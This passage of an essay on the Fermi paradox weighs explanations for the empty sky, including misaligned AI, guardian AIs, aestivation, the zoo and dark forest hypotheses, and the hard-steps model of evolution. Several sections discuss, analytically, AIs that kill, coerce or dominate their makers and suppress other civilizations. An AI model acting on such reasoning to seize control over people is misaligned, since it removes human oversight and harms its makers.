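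The remaining proposal is that another AI stops the misaligned one. This explains little if both are on the same planet. If a well-behaved AI defeats a dangerous one, the civilization survives and can expand, and if the two destroy each other, the result is another case of collapse. In the more interesting version, an AI that spread through the Galaxy long ago suppresses any newcomer that tries to do the same. One commenter on Lewis's post imagined hidden outposts on every planet that wipe out any civilization able and inclined to convert the Galaxy. Another thought that an older AI might let species get as far as ours has and no further.

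This proposal has an advantage over the others, because one guardian can stop every civilization, so a million of them don't have to fail independently. But the guardian must itself have spread everywhere while leaving the stars looking untouched. Guardians in different galaxies would also have to behave alike. If each of the 100,000 galaxies that astronomers have surveyed for waste heat had its own guardian, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 guardians could use most of their galaxy's starlight. A single guardian for all of these galaxies would have to be very old and very fast.

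A physical barrier would be stronger because it could apply without exception. Another commenter suggested that the smallest self-sustaining set of machines may be too large to fit in a starship. That would keep civilizations from spreading whether or not they encountered dangerous AI, so it would explain the silence without giving AI any role.

AI could still be a small part of the filter. Suppose that dangerous but dependent AI destroys 99 percent of civilizations, that 90 percent of the AIs that later take over have no interest in expanding, and that 90 percent of the rest collapse before they launch anything. Only one civilization in 10,000 would then produce a visible expander. Even a catastrophe on that scale would account for only four of the roughly twenty powers of ten in Hanson's filter.

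### Aligned AI would be visible too

An AI that did what its makers wanted would also have reasons to spread. Its makers might want resources, protection from disasters or room for more people, and it would be as good at building probes as a misaligned one. Grace therefore applies her argument to both peaceful and horrible colonization, neither of which we see.

Let a be the share of civilizations whose advanced AI is aligned, and let pₐ and pₘ be the chances that an aligned and a misaligned AI lead to a visible expansion. The chance per civilization is then

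p = a × pₐ + (1 − a) × pₘ

If aligned and misaligned AI are equally likely to expand visibly, a drops out and the silence limits only p. An empty sky is then as compatible with every civilization having solved alignment as with none having done so.

We could infer something about alignment from the silence only if we knew whether aligned or misaligned AIs expand more often, and nobody has evidence about that. Suppose that 100 civilizations have reached advanced AI, and that aligned AIs expand visibly 1 percent of the time and misaligned ones 3 percent, perhaps because aligned AIs leave other living worlds alone. The chance of an empty sky would then be 37 percent if all the AIs were aligned and 5 percent if none were, so an empty sky would favor alignment by a factor of nearly eight. But misaligned AIs might expand less often, because more of them collapse or fight their makers to mutual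 ruin. If the two percentages were swapped, an empty sky would favor misalignment by the same factor.

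## Whether advanced civilizations could stay quiet

A civilization could survive advanced AI, or an AI could outlive its makers, and the sky would still look empty if the survivors preferred to stay quiet. They might be asleep until the universe gets colder, absorbed in small, dense computers, hiding, or spread across the Galaxy on a scale too small for telescopes to detect. These ideas explain the silence by what aliens want, so Hart's objection about motives applies to all of them.

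### The monocultural fallacy

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), who set out the reasoning behind the G-HAT search for waste heat, used the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake Hart had identified. The fallacy is to take a motive that could plausibly govern one culture of one alien species and apply it to every culture of every species throughout the Galaxy's history.

Even a single species would split into many cultures once it spread. Governments hold people together through communication and sometimes coercion, and both get harder as distances grow. Wright and colleagues argue that a ruler could not control colonies so distant that light would take more than a lifetime to reach them. A modest, stable way of life would not keep everyone at home either, since colonies could still launch an occasional ship for many reasons, and even slow, rare launches would be enough to fill the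 Galaxy. Faster-than-light travel would let one government rule a galaxy, but known physics gives no way to achieve it.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that old civilizations have already spread and are now aestivating, which is what biologists call sleeping through a hot season. They would be waiting for computation to get cheaper. According to Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

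E = kT ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. A computer can in principle avoid most erasures by making every step reversible, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The coldest surroundings in the far future will be the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which cools as the universe expands until it reaches a floor set by the accelerating expansion.

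| When | Background temperature | Bits that one joule can erase | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.7 K | 4 × 10²² | none |
| In 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | 10³¹ | 300 million |
| In 1.4 trillion years | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 4 × 10⁵² | 10³⁰ |

At the lowest temperature, the energy in the Earth's mass could power more computation than the energy in the whole observable universe could today. The 10³⁰-fold gain is a theoretical maximum, though. A civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies, running near that temperature, would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure to get rid of the heat. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvins more realistic, and the resulting 300-million-fold gain is still a good reason to wait.

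Sleeping civilizations could let the stars burn, because a typical star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into light. They would care more about losing matter permanently. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest looking for galaxies where something suppresses the formation of very massive stars, which collapse into black holes, or for clusters with more mass than standard cosmology predicts. Steering a galaxy away from a collision over a billion years would be impossible to miss, because it would release as much light as 500 trillion Suns. Astronomers see nothing like that, so any sleepers nearby cannot be trying to save mass on that scale.

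The physics of the proposal has a more serious problem. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, deny that waiting gains anything at present. (Bennett's work on reversible computing is part of what the proposal builds on.) Erasing a bit means moving its entropy, or disorder, somewhere else. Landauer's cost depends on the background temperature only if the entropy has to go into the background. But today's universe is full of things that are out of equilibrium, such as hot bodies near cold ones. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasures and push the entropy into the cold one, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits that such a reservoir can absorb is

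N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is its present entropy and S_max is the most it could hold with the same energy. The background temperature does not appear in the formula, so a civilization could do this work now and lose nothing.

Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would be worthwhile once a civilization had taken control of all the matter within reach and run it down to a uniform temperature. That stage has plainly not arrived, because hot stars still shine in cold space. They add that their model omits features of an expanding universe that might undermine both sides' conclusions. As it stands, though, their reply removes the reason to sleep and also gives a patient civilization a reason to act now, since every star shining into empty space uses up the resource it would want to keep. Such a civilization should be enclosing stars or putting them out, and astronomers would have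 a good chance of noticing either.

### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart thinks advanced civilizations withdraw instead of waiting. Smart (2012) argues in *The transcension hypothesis* that intelligence moves into ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers and ends up in something like a black hole. Human technology gives the idea some support, since engineers have gained more from shrinking transistors than from building enormous structures. Smart thinks black holes would attract such a civilization because they could supply energy, serve as ideal computers and, since time runs slowly near them, carry their users quickly into the future.

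A single civilization that stayed outside and expanded would be enough to refute this explanation. Smart replies that transcension is a developmental process, like the growth of an embryo, which produces much the same result in identical twins despite many random differences along the way. Exceptions would be "developmental failures" and very rare in mature civilizations. But embryos develop reliably because natural selection removed those that did not, over an immense number of generations. Civilizations have no comparable history, unless universes reproduce through black holes, a further speculation that Smart draws on. Even with that history of selection, many pregnancies miscarry, whereas Smart's explanation requires that there be no visible failures at all.

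Ivliev's argument for backups applies here too, because a civilization that had put everything it valued into one dense computer would have an unusually strong reason to keep a copy elsewhere.

Smart predicts that radio leakage from every young civilization should stop abruptly when it turns inward, and that planets with signs of life should be scarcer in the inner part of the Galaxy's habitable zone, where civilizations are older. Both observations could have causes other than transcension. A civilization would also fall silent if it died or switched from broadcasting to cables, and life might be scarce in the inner Galaxy for ordinary astronomical reasons. Waste heat is a better test. The astronomer Avi Loeb told Universe Today that even the most advanced civilization could not stop producing it. But the heat from a few compact computers would be very hard to detect.

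### Zoos

Perhaps aliens are active but hide from us in particular. In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, which holds that they have set Earth aside as a nature reserve. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) lists his variants, which range from a strict ban on visits, to visits by a few discreet scientists, to a laboratory in which all life on Earth is the experiment.

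A single message or spacecraft would end the secrecy, so someone would have to make and enforce a rule of silence. Thomas Hair suggested in 2011 that the first civilization might have had a long enough head start to teach its customs to all the others. Duncan Forgan replied in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) that distance would keep this influence from reaching them all, and he later quantified the effect.

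In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) scattered simulated civilizations around a ring between 20,000 and 33,000 light-years from the center of the Galaxy and gave each a random starting date and lifetime. A civilization joined an older one's group if the older one's signals could reach it before it matured. With lifetimes of 100,000 years and starting dates that varied by about 100 million years, nearly every civilization was on its own until the simulation contained more than 300 of them. When the starting dates varied by only about a million years, the number of groups still never fell much below three. A single "Galactic Club" formed only if all the civilizations lasted much longer than a million years and arose close together in time.

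Forgan also concludes that one ancient, long-lived civilization would not be enough to unite the Galaxy. That seems too strong, because light crosses his ring in about 65,000 years, so a civilization that had been broadcasting for a billion years would have reached almost every newcomer in time. He is more convincing when he concludes that if the whole Galaxy does follow one rule, someone probably imposed it, by politics or by force.

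The zoo hypothesis is hard to test because it proposes that alien civilizations are deliberately avoiding detection. Staying out of contact with Earth would not hide a Dyson swarm, though, so these civilizations would also have to live without large amounts of energy or disguise whole stars.

### Dark forests and destroyer probes

Fear could make advanced civilizations hide. In the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, civilizations cannot tell which of their neighbors are dangerous, so they keep silent and strike first at anyone they find. The distances between civilizations make this fear reasonable. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a ship moving so close to the speed of light that its signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does.

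Striking first is less obviously sensible once a third party might be watching. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen earlier treatments of the decision and found that ten assume a known set of players. In his own model, a civilization that has located another one wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. It can strike, collaborate or do neither, and it can never be sure that it has found everyone nearby. Let m be the extra survival time it expects from its best option if no unseen party acts, a its chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it, and n the number of steps after the first. That option is sure to remain the best one in expectation only if the probability w that an unseen party acts satisfies

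w ≤ m / (m + a(n − 1))

Dam considers a case that strongly favors striking, in which the neighbor is certain to attack and its attacks succeed 99 percent of the time. The civilization survives a peaceful step with probability 0.9, and its own strike also works with probability 0.9. Over two later steps, striking gives it 2.63 expected steps of survival, compared with 1.91 for not striking. The limit on w is then about 45 percent, and it falls to about 4 percent with 200 later steps. Above the limit, striking may still be right, but that depends on how the civilization thinks unseen parties would act, since they might punish an attacker or help a peaceful neighbor. The dark forest argument therefore works only if civilizations share a particular view of strangers as well as a wish to survive.

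The hypothesis also explains radio silence much better than it explains the absence of expansion, because a civilization that fears attack has good reason to live in more than one place as well as to avoid broadcasting. A powerful, long-lived beacon would be evidence against the hypothesis, since if it were true, somebody should have destroyed the sender.

In the Berserker hypothesis, named after Fred Saberhagen's science fiction stories, a civilization sends out self-replicating probes to find and destroy possible rivals. One civilization could silence a whole galaxy this way without any other's agreement. Wright and colleagues object that by the time the probes had crossed the Galaxy, colonies on the far side would have had millions of years to prepare. If the probes could improve fast enough to win anyway, they would amount to a galaxy-wide civilization themselves, and we would have to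 explain why we don't see them. This second objection only partly succeeds, because small machines that spend most of their time waiting would be very hard to notice.

Humanity's existence is a better clue, because probes that sterilized living planets would have prevented us from evolving. Any destroyers must therefore wait for some later trigger. Radio does not seem to be the trigger, at least for probes close by, since humans have used it for more than a century. Astronomers could test the idea by searching the Solar System for dormant machines, but finding one would not show whether it was a weapon or an observatory.

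### Spreading without showing

Aliens might also spread across many star systems, leave the stars and living planets nearly as they found them, and interfere only when a newcomer threatened to become a rival. They might do this to avoid alarming other powers, to study young civilizations, or to keep their own settlements from growing strong enough to fight one another. Hanson's model of visible expanders leaves this possibility out. One objection is that louder competitors would have more energy and so spread faster. But energy from Dyson swarms may not speed up the expansion front, because a few lightweight scouts could set its pace.

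According to Ivliev, such an expansion would need an AI-run industry that can build, repair and extend itself away from its home planet. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from having one. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to visit every star within 100 light-years. If each successful probe then built two or three more, the network would grow to between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. He expects the outposts to use little power, lie dormant for long periods, stay off living worlds and limit their own copying, partly because an AI would recognize runaway replication as a danger.

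Keeping a billion outposts quiet is harder than building them. In Ivliev's scenario, the founders keep the authority to shut down any outpost, but an order to one 10,000 light-years away would take 10,000 years to arrive. If each of a billion outposts had even a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning the policy of silence, about a thousand would abandon it. To prevent this, the founders would need local police, or copies whose goals never change.

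Ivliev thinks we would probably have found some trace of quiet machines by now if they surrounded us, so he infers that no old civilization near enough to reach us ever developed AI-run space industry. The inference is premature, because existing searches of the Solar System would miss a small, dormant probe. He recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits. A thorough search that found nothing would make his conclusion much stronger.

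The same search is also relevant to Popov's suggestion that rational AIs see no point in galactic expansion. Such AIs would leave no probes in the Solar System, so finding even one ancient probe, such as a backup left by the AIs Ivliev describes, would show that at least one civilization had not behaved as Popov expects. A Solar System without probes would fit Popov's view, but it would fit a galaxy without civilizations equally well.

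### A single early enforcer

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a forum post, argues that either humanity is first or something prevents civilizations like ours from making a large mark on the cosmos. Space industry on that scale needs enormous amounts of computation, and the post argues that anyone with that much computation will build artificial general intelligence first, because it brings benefits sooner. It also claims that biological beings would never restrain themselves for long, so the restraint must come from an AI powerful enough to impose it by killing its makers, persuading them or coercing them. The post considers coercion most likely, because persuasion would have to work on everyone forever, and an AI that killed its makers would still have to choose to stay small itself.

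A commenter objected that we see no large AI civilizations either, so whether AIs dominate their makers is beside the point. The author answered that one dominant AI with stable preferences could enforce a policy more consistently than a population could. That is a fair answer to the problem of factions within a civilization, but it doesn't explain why AIs built by different species for different purposes would all prefer to stay small. The post also gives little reason to set aside the possibility that humanity is first, which would explain the silence without requiring anyone to agree.

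A single enforcer, like the guardian AI that commenters on Lewis's post imagined, could make that agreement unnecessary if it arose early enough. Sandberg and colleagues use this idea to defend aestivation. Sleeping civilizations would leave machines on watch to protect their resources, and these machines might forbid anyone to launch self-replicating probes. Slowly adding backup copies could keep such a system going for an extremely long time. We might then live inside one large, orderly domain even if civilizations elsewhere behaved differently.

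The domain would have to be large. Suppose that the enforcer started near us and spread at speed v. We see a place at distance D as it was D/c years ago, and the enforcer needed D/v years to get there. To account for what we see at that distance, it must have set out at least

D/v + D/c

years ago. At a tenth of the speed of light, an enforcer could cover the whole Milky Way with a head start of 1.1 million years, which is very little in a galaxy 10 billion years old. But that would leave the other galaxies unexplained. To account for an empty sky out to a billion light-years, an enforcer moving at half the speed of light would need a head start of three billion years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. No visible rival could have got going anywhere in that region before the enforcer arrived.

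The enforcer would also have to stay united across those distances. The argument that light-speed delays break up cultures is strongest for mortal beings whose children form their own ideas. An AI that copied its goals exactly and checked the copies might keep to one policy for much longer, so it is a better candidate for the enforcer than any biological government. The enforcer must also leave nearly all the energy around it unused for billions of years, and its motive for this is harder to explain. The best-developed explanation, that it is waiting for a colder universe, fails if Bennett and colleagues are right. Fear of a rival outside its domain might be the motive instead.

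A visibly expanding civilization anywhere inside the supposed domain would refute the idea. Otherwise, the most direct test is to launch a self-replicating probe and see whether anything stops it, which humanity may eventually do for its own reasons.

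## The geological record: what life's early start on Earth says about its origin

If life almost never begins, there would be hardly any aliens, which would explain why we haven't detected any. Earth is the only planet where researchers can check how long life took to appear, and at first sight the evidence suggests that life starts easily. Zircon crystals show that Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest traces of life date from about 3.5 billion years ago, and possibly from more than 4 billion. After one find in Greenland, the geologist Abigail Allwood wrote in 2016 that "life is not a fussy, reluctant and unlikely thing". If she was right, the origin of life cannot be the early filter.

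### Why an early start might be no surprise

That argument treats Earth as a random pick from all habitable planets. But if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, observers will arise only on planets where life started early.

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, considers a case in which evolution always needs 3.7 billion years to get from the first cells to creatures who can date rocks. The brightening Sun will probably make Earth unlivable in about 0.9 billion years, so life would have had to start by 2.8 billion years ago for such creatures to appear in time. It could have started between 4.4 and 2.8 billion years ago, and a start 3.7 billion years ago is near the middle of that range. Observers would find a date in this range even if life began on only one planet in a trillion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983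 that an early start is consistent with life being rare.

The selection effect weakens the evidence but does not necessarily eliminate it, because a start in the first few percent of the allowed period would still be somewhat surprising if life were slow to begin.

### How much the date can tell us

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how surprising. They assumed that life starts on a suitable planet at a constant average rate of λ times per billion years, so the chance that it has started within t billion years is 1 − e^(−λt). Let t₁ be the time from when Earth became habitable to the first evidence of life. Let t₂ be the longest that life could have taken while still leaving time for observers to evolve by now. Given that observers exist, the chance of a start as early as Earth's is

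(1 − e^(−λt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λt₂))

If λ is large, this probability is close to 1 because life starts quickly. If λ is tiny, the probability approaches t₁/t₂, because life starts on very few planets, but when it does start within the period, it is equally likely to do so at any moment.

In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, t₁ is 200 million years and t₂ is 3 billion years. An early start is then almost certain if life begins easily and has a 1 in 15 chance if life hardly ever begins, so the evidence can multiply the odds of easy abiogenesis by at most 15. This multiplier, called a Bayes factor, is only 1.1 in a conservative case where t₁ is 800 million years and t₂ is 900 million.

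The leveling off matters most for the Great Filter. A rate of one living planet in a thousand and a rate of one in the observable universe predict Earth's early start equally well, so no date from Earth's rocks can show which is correct.

Conclusions about λ therefore depend heavily on the prior, the probabilities given to different rates before looking at the evidence. Spiegel and Turner compared three priors, each covering rates up to 1,000 origins per billion years. The table shows what each prior implies in the optimistic case about a low rate (less than one origin per billion years).

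| Prior | What it treats as equally likely | Chance of a low rate before the evidence | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equal ranges of the rate | 0.1% | about 0.01% |
| Log-uniform | Each power of ten of the rate | 50% | about 12% |
| Inverse-uniform | Equal ranges of the average waiting time | 99.9% | about 99% |

The uniform and inverse-uniform priors almost entirely determine the result before the evidence is considered. Spiegel and Turner prefer the log-uniform prior, which suits someone who does not know even the rough size of λ, but its result depends on the lowest rate it allows. The table's log-uniform prior stops at 0.001 per billion years. If it instead extends down to 10⁻²², roughly one origin in the observable universe, the probability of a low rate given the evidence is close to 40 percent.

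An earlier, more confident result also depended on a hidden prior. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95 percent confidence that life has more than a 13 percent chance of starting on an Earth-like planet within a billion years. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, objected that life's early start here does not rule out a single origin in the history of the universe. Spiegel and Turner found that the 2002 analysis had implicitly used a uniform prior on the probability of life starting, which gives an 87 percent chance to values above 13 percent before any evidence is considered.

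### Kipping's odds

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) treated the rate at which intelligence evolves as a second unknown. He also avoided choosing a prior over all possible rates by comparing two extremes, one in which life starts almost at once and one in which it typically takes far longer than it did on Earth.

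Let T be the total time for which Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years, and let t be the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. Suppose that life and intelligence are both slow to arise. On the rare planets where both arise in time, every pair of waiting times that adds up to less than T is equally likely. Earth's record confines each of the two waits to a range of length t, and the chance of landing in both ranges is 2t²/T². If life instead starts at once, only the wait for intelligence varies, and the chance is t/T. Dividing the second chance by the first gives

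odds of fast against slow = T / (2t)

This is a minimum, because the odds rise if intelligence evolves more quickly. (For t above about 0.9 billion years the formula is slightly different.)

| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | t in millions of years | Minimum odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Western Australia | 3.465 | 939 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered mounds called stromatolites in Greenland | 3.7 | 700 | 3.8 to 1 |
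| Carbon in an Australian zircon | 4.1 | 304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor, dated from genes | 4.2 | 204 | 13 to 1 |

Kipping's 2020 paper, which used the microfossils and the zircon, also found odds of about 3 to 2, close to even, that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history could be rerun. Intelligence took about four billion years to evolve here, which rules out that it typically evolves fast, but the record gives little evidence of whether that time was typical or unusually fast. Evolution may also involve several rare steps in sequence, which the model combines into one.

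The 2025 paper used the same formula with an earlier date for life. This raised the odds above 10 to 1, the conventional threshold for strong evidence, for the first time. Kipping found that the odds stay at or above 10 to 1 however long the biosphere lasts, even if an unknown civilization appeared on Earth 535 million years ago. If life began on Mars and a meteorite carried it here, the odds are between 9 and 10.5 to 1.

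However, 13 to 1 is no higher than Spiegel and Turner allowed in their optimistic case. It is also a Bayes factor, so it equals the final odds only for someone who first thought fast and slow starts equally likely. A log-uniform prior from 10⁻²² to 1,000 origins per billion years puts 22 of its 25 powers of ten below one per billion years. The prior odds are then 22 to 3 against a fast start, and multiplying the odds in favor by 13 raises the probability of a fast start to only about 64 percent.

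### How secure the new date is

The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, is the organism from which all known cellular life descends. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it lived between 4.09 and 4.33 billion years ago. The estimate comes from a molecular clock, which converts differences between the genes of living species into time. The study used five pairs of genes, each produced by a duplication before LUCA lived. Each pair's family tree contains LUCA twice, so the same fossil dates can calibrate the tree in two places. LUCA already had about 2,600 proteins and an early immune system, and it lived among other microbes, so life must have started earlier.

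The odds are sensitive to this date. At the young end of that range, 4.09 billion years, they fall to about 8 to 1. Moody and colleagues also give a wider range, combining their analyses, that extends to 3.94 billion years. At that date the odds would be about 6 to 1. *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, a 2026 study that built its own molecular clock, began by assuming that LUCA could have lived at any time between 4.4 and 3.5 billion years ago. At 3.5 billion years, the odds would be about 3 to 1.

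Standard molecular clocks may also make early life look too old, because they assume that cells have always built proteins from the 20 amino acids they use today. Early cells probably used fewer. *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* (Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues, 2025) simulated proteins whose set of amino acids grew by one as they evolved, and found that the standard method overestimated the age of the family tree by 21 percent on average. For one real family of ancient enzymes, the standard method implied that life began at least 3 billion years before the Earth formed.

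Two of the five gene pairs in the LUCA study belong to that enzyme family. Moody and colleagues got compatible dates from single genes, including genes outside the family, but Douglas and colleagues found traces of a smaller amino acid alphabet in other ancient proteins too. Their correction is still rough. On the real enzymes, it moved the estimated age closer to Earth's age by less than 4 percent in four of seven tests and further from it in two. The bias probably exists, but nobody yet knows how much it would change the date of LUCA.

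The known rocks cannot settle when life began. The review *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution of the biosphere* (Westall, 2025) finds evidence of life from before 4 billion years ago rare and contentious. The carbon in a 4.1-billion-year-old zircon could have come from meteorites or from chemistry in the crust. Heat and pressure have badly deformed the Greenland rocks that may contain traces of early life. Signs of life become abundant only from about 3.5 billion years ago.

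Westall also cites a recent estimate that dates the Moon-forming collision to about 4.36 billion years ago, some 150 million years later than Moody and colleagues assumed. The collision would have sterilized the planet, so if LUCA still lived 4.2 billion years ago, life had even less time to start, and the odds for a fast start would rise. But Moody and colleagues used the collision as the upper limit on LUCA's age, so a later collision might also make LUCA younger.

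### Does our existence count as evidence?

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, thinks the debate concedes too much to the selection effect. He accepts that the early date alone proves little, but argues that the existence of life on Earth is evidence in itself. He asks how likely life on Earth was before it began, just as someone who has seen a coin land heads three times can still ask how likely that was before the tosses. He puts this probability at nearly 1 if abiogenesis is easy and less than 1 in 10 if it is hard, which gives odds of more than 10 to 1 that it is easy.

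The coin is a poor comparison because the person tossing it would have been there to see tails, whereas nobody would have been here to record a lifeless Earth. The selection effect that Bostrom described therefore still applies. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, accept his reasoning but apply it to all the planets in the observable universe together. If the expected number of civilizations is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). Our existence then rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only values of n below about 0.05, which is far too weak a limit to show that life begins easily.

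Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a similar result by another route. They use a close relative of the self-sampling assumption that counts everything the reasoner knows as evidence. Their formula contains both Brewer's earlier one and a simplified version of Kipping's, which turn out to differ only in whether today's date counts as evidence or as background. It adds one new factor, the chance that life arises anywhere at all:

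1 − e^(−NλT)

Here N is the number of habitable planets and T is how long each stays suitable. With 10²⁰ such planets, this factor counts heavily only against rates so low that life would be expected on fewer than one of them. They conclude that the early start does not rule out very rare life. This result assumes that the number of observers on a planet does not depend on when life began there, an assumption they admit may be unrealistic. The self-indication assumption would favor common life much more strongly, regardless of the geological evidence.

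### A fast start on a rare kind of planet

Even if life did start fast on Earth, it could be rare elsewhere. Kipping points out that his result applies only to planets with conditions like Earth's, and nobody knows how common those are. Suppose life starts within 100 million years on one rocky planet in a billion, where the chemistry is right, and never starts on the others. Life would then be extremely rare, but every observer would find that it started early on their own planet. The filter would be the first step in Hanson's chain, the right star system, rather than abiogenesis. Spiegel and Turner similarly note that if the rate varies between planets, observers will mostly live where it is unusually high.

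Conditions can also change on a single planet, but Kipping's formula assumes that life could have started at any time in Earth's 5.3 billion habitable years. If Earth had the right chemistry only when it was young, life had to start early or not at all, however unlikely it was. If that chemistry lasted 500 million years, Spiegel and Turner's ratio for a start within 200 million years is only 2.5. Kipping replies that life itself caused much of the change in Earth's environment, and that changes after life began do not affect the calculation. This is a fair defense of a simple model, but it does not show that a lifeless Earth would have stayed suitable for life to begin for billions of years.

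### What a second origin would add

Finding life that began independently of ours would be much stronger evidence than any improvement in the dates. The selection effect would not weaken it, because we could have existed without an inhabited neighbor. Spiegel and Turner considered a discovery that life had arisen on Mars during a period of 500 million years. To include it, they multiplied the earlier likelihood by

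1 − e^(−0.5λ)

For small λ this is about λ/2, so it keeps shrinking as the rate falls instead of leveling off. At a rate of 0.001 per billion years the factor is 1 in 2,000, and at a rate a billion times lower it is 1 in 2 trillion. Finding a second origin of life could therefore rule out the extremely low rates that Earth's record leaves open, at least for planets like the two where life had started. A separate origin on Earth would do the same.

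Researchers announced possible signs of life twice in 2025, on the exoplanet K2-18 b and in a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls. According to *Comparing astrobiologists' confidence in extraterrestrial life claims*, astrobiologists found the Martian evidence notably more persuasive. But rocks have travelled between Mars and Earth, so even confirmed Martian microbes would count as a second origin of life only if researchers could show that the microbes were unrelated to life on Earth.

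## The timing of evolution: the hard-steps model and its critics

The date of life's origin is a poor guide to how easily life begins, but we can also date the later steps from Earth's record. Carter argued in 1983 that the date of the latest step, the arrival of intelligent observers, shows that intelligence is rare. If he was right, at least part of the Great Filter is behind us.

### Carter's coincidence

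Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in all. Carter thought it odd that these times agree within a factor of about two, since evolution determines one and nuclear fusion the other. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes three possibilities he considered for how long intelligence usually takes to evolve on a planet like ours.

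If observers usually take far less time to evolve than the Sun allows, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth, and Carter could think of no reason why we would have arrived so late. If they usually take about as long as the Sun lasts, the match between that lifetime and the time we took is just a coincidence. If they usually take far longer, most planets become uninhabitable before any observers evolve. The few exceptions must produce observers before that happens, probably well into the time available. Carter preferred this last possibility because it would lead us to expect the match.

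### Why hard steps come evenly spaced

Carter proposed that intelligence requires a small number of hard steps, each of which takes much longer on average than the planet's habitable lifetime. Let *T* be that lifetime and *a* the average wait for one hard step. The chance that the step happens in time is then about *T*/*a*, and if it does, it is about equally likely to happen at any moment in that lifetime.

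With n hard steps, the chance that all of them happen in time is the product of their separate chances. They must also happen in the right order, which is one of n! possible orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1). So the chance of completing the sequence is about

Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

In the hard-steps model, the probability that a planet produces observers grows as the nth power of T, where n is the number of hard steps and T is how long the planet stays habitable. With four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 16 times as likely to produce observers.

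On the rare planets that complete the sequence, the dates of the steps are like n points dropped at random onto a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, including the wait before the first step and the time left after the last, and every gap has the same average length:

average gap = T / (n + 1)

The formula no longer contains the waiting times. On planets where both steps happen, a step that usually takes 100 billion years will take as long, on average, as one that usually takes 100 trillion.

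*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers introduced the same model in 1953 to explain cancer. A cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and each would usually take longer than a human life. But a body has about 30 trillion cells, so one of them often gets all the mutations, and the risk rises with age as the power law predicts. Cancer researchers can check the law against many patients, but we can check it against only one planet, and we are here to do so only because evolution completed the steps on it.

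### How many steps

The last gap is the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable, and its length gives an estimate of n, the number of hard steps. Carter first assumed that about half of a 10-billion-year window remained, which suggested only one or two steps. Later climate models had the brightening Sun ending complex life in only about a billion years, so Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight steps, with five or six the best fit, in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

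Hanson and colleagues give an example with a window of 5.4 billion years. If 1.1 billion years remain, then 5.4/(n + 1) = 1.1, and n is about 3.9. The wait for life to appear is another gap, so the same formula applies. A wait of 0.4 billion years gives n = 12.5, and the plausible range of 0.2 to 0.8 billion years gives values from 26 down to 5.7. They settle on a middle estimate of at least six.

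These estimates differ so much because a single random gap can easily be much longer or shorter than average. With only one hard step, the chance of having 1.1 billion years or less remaining would be about 20 percent. With twelve, the chance of having at least that much would be about 6 percent, so neither one step nor twelve can be ruled out. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, also found that if disasters can undo a step, hard steps may happen quickly or in clusters, so earlier estimates of n may be too low.

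### Which steps

A hard step must be necessary for human existence, and it should have happened only once, since a second occurrence would suggest it was not so hard. Eyes are a poor candidate because they evolved perhaps 40 times. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of candidates and picked out the five most popular.

| Candidate | Lists that include it, out of eight | Rough date of the oldest secure evidence |
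|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 | 3.5 billion years ago |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 5 | 2.4 billion years ago |
| Eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus | 6 | 1.65 billion years ago |
| Animals | 4 | 0.6 billion years ago |
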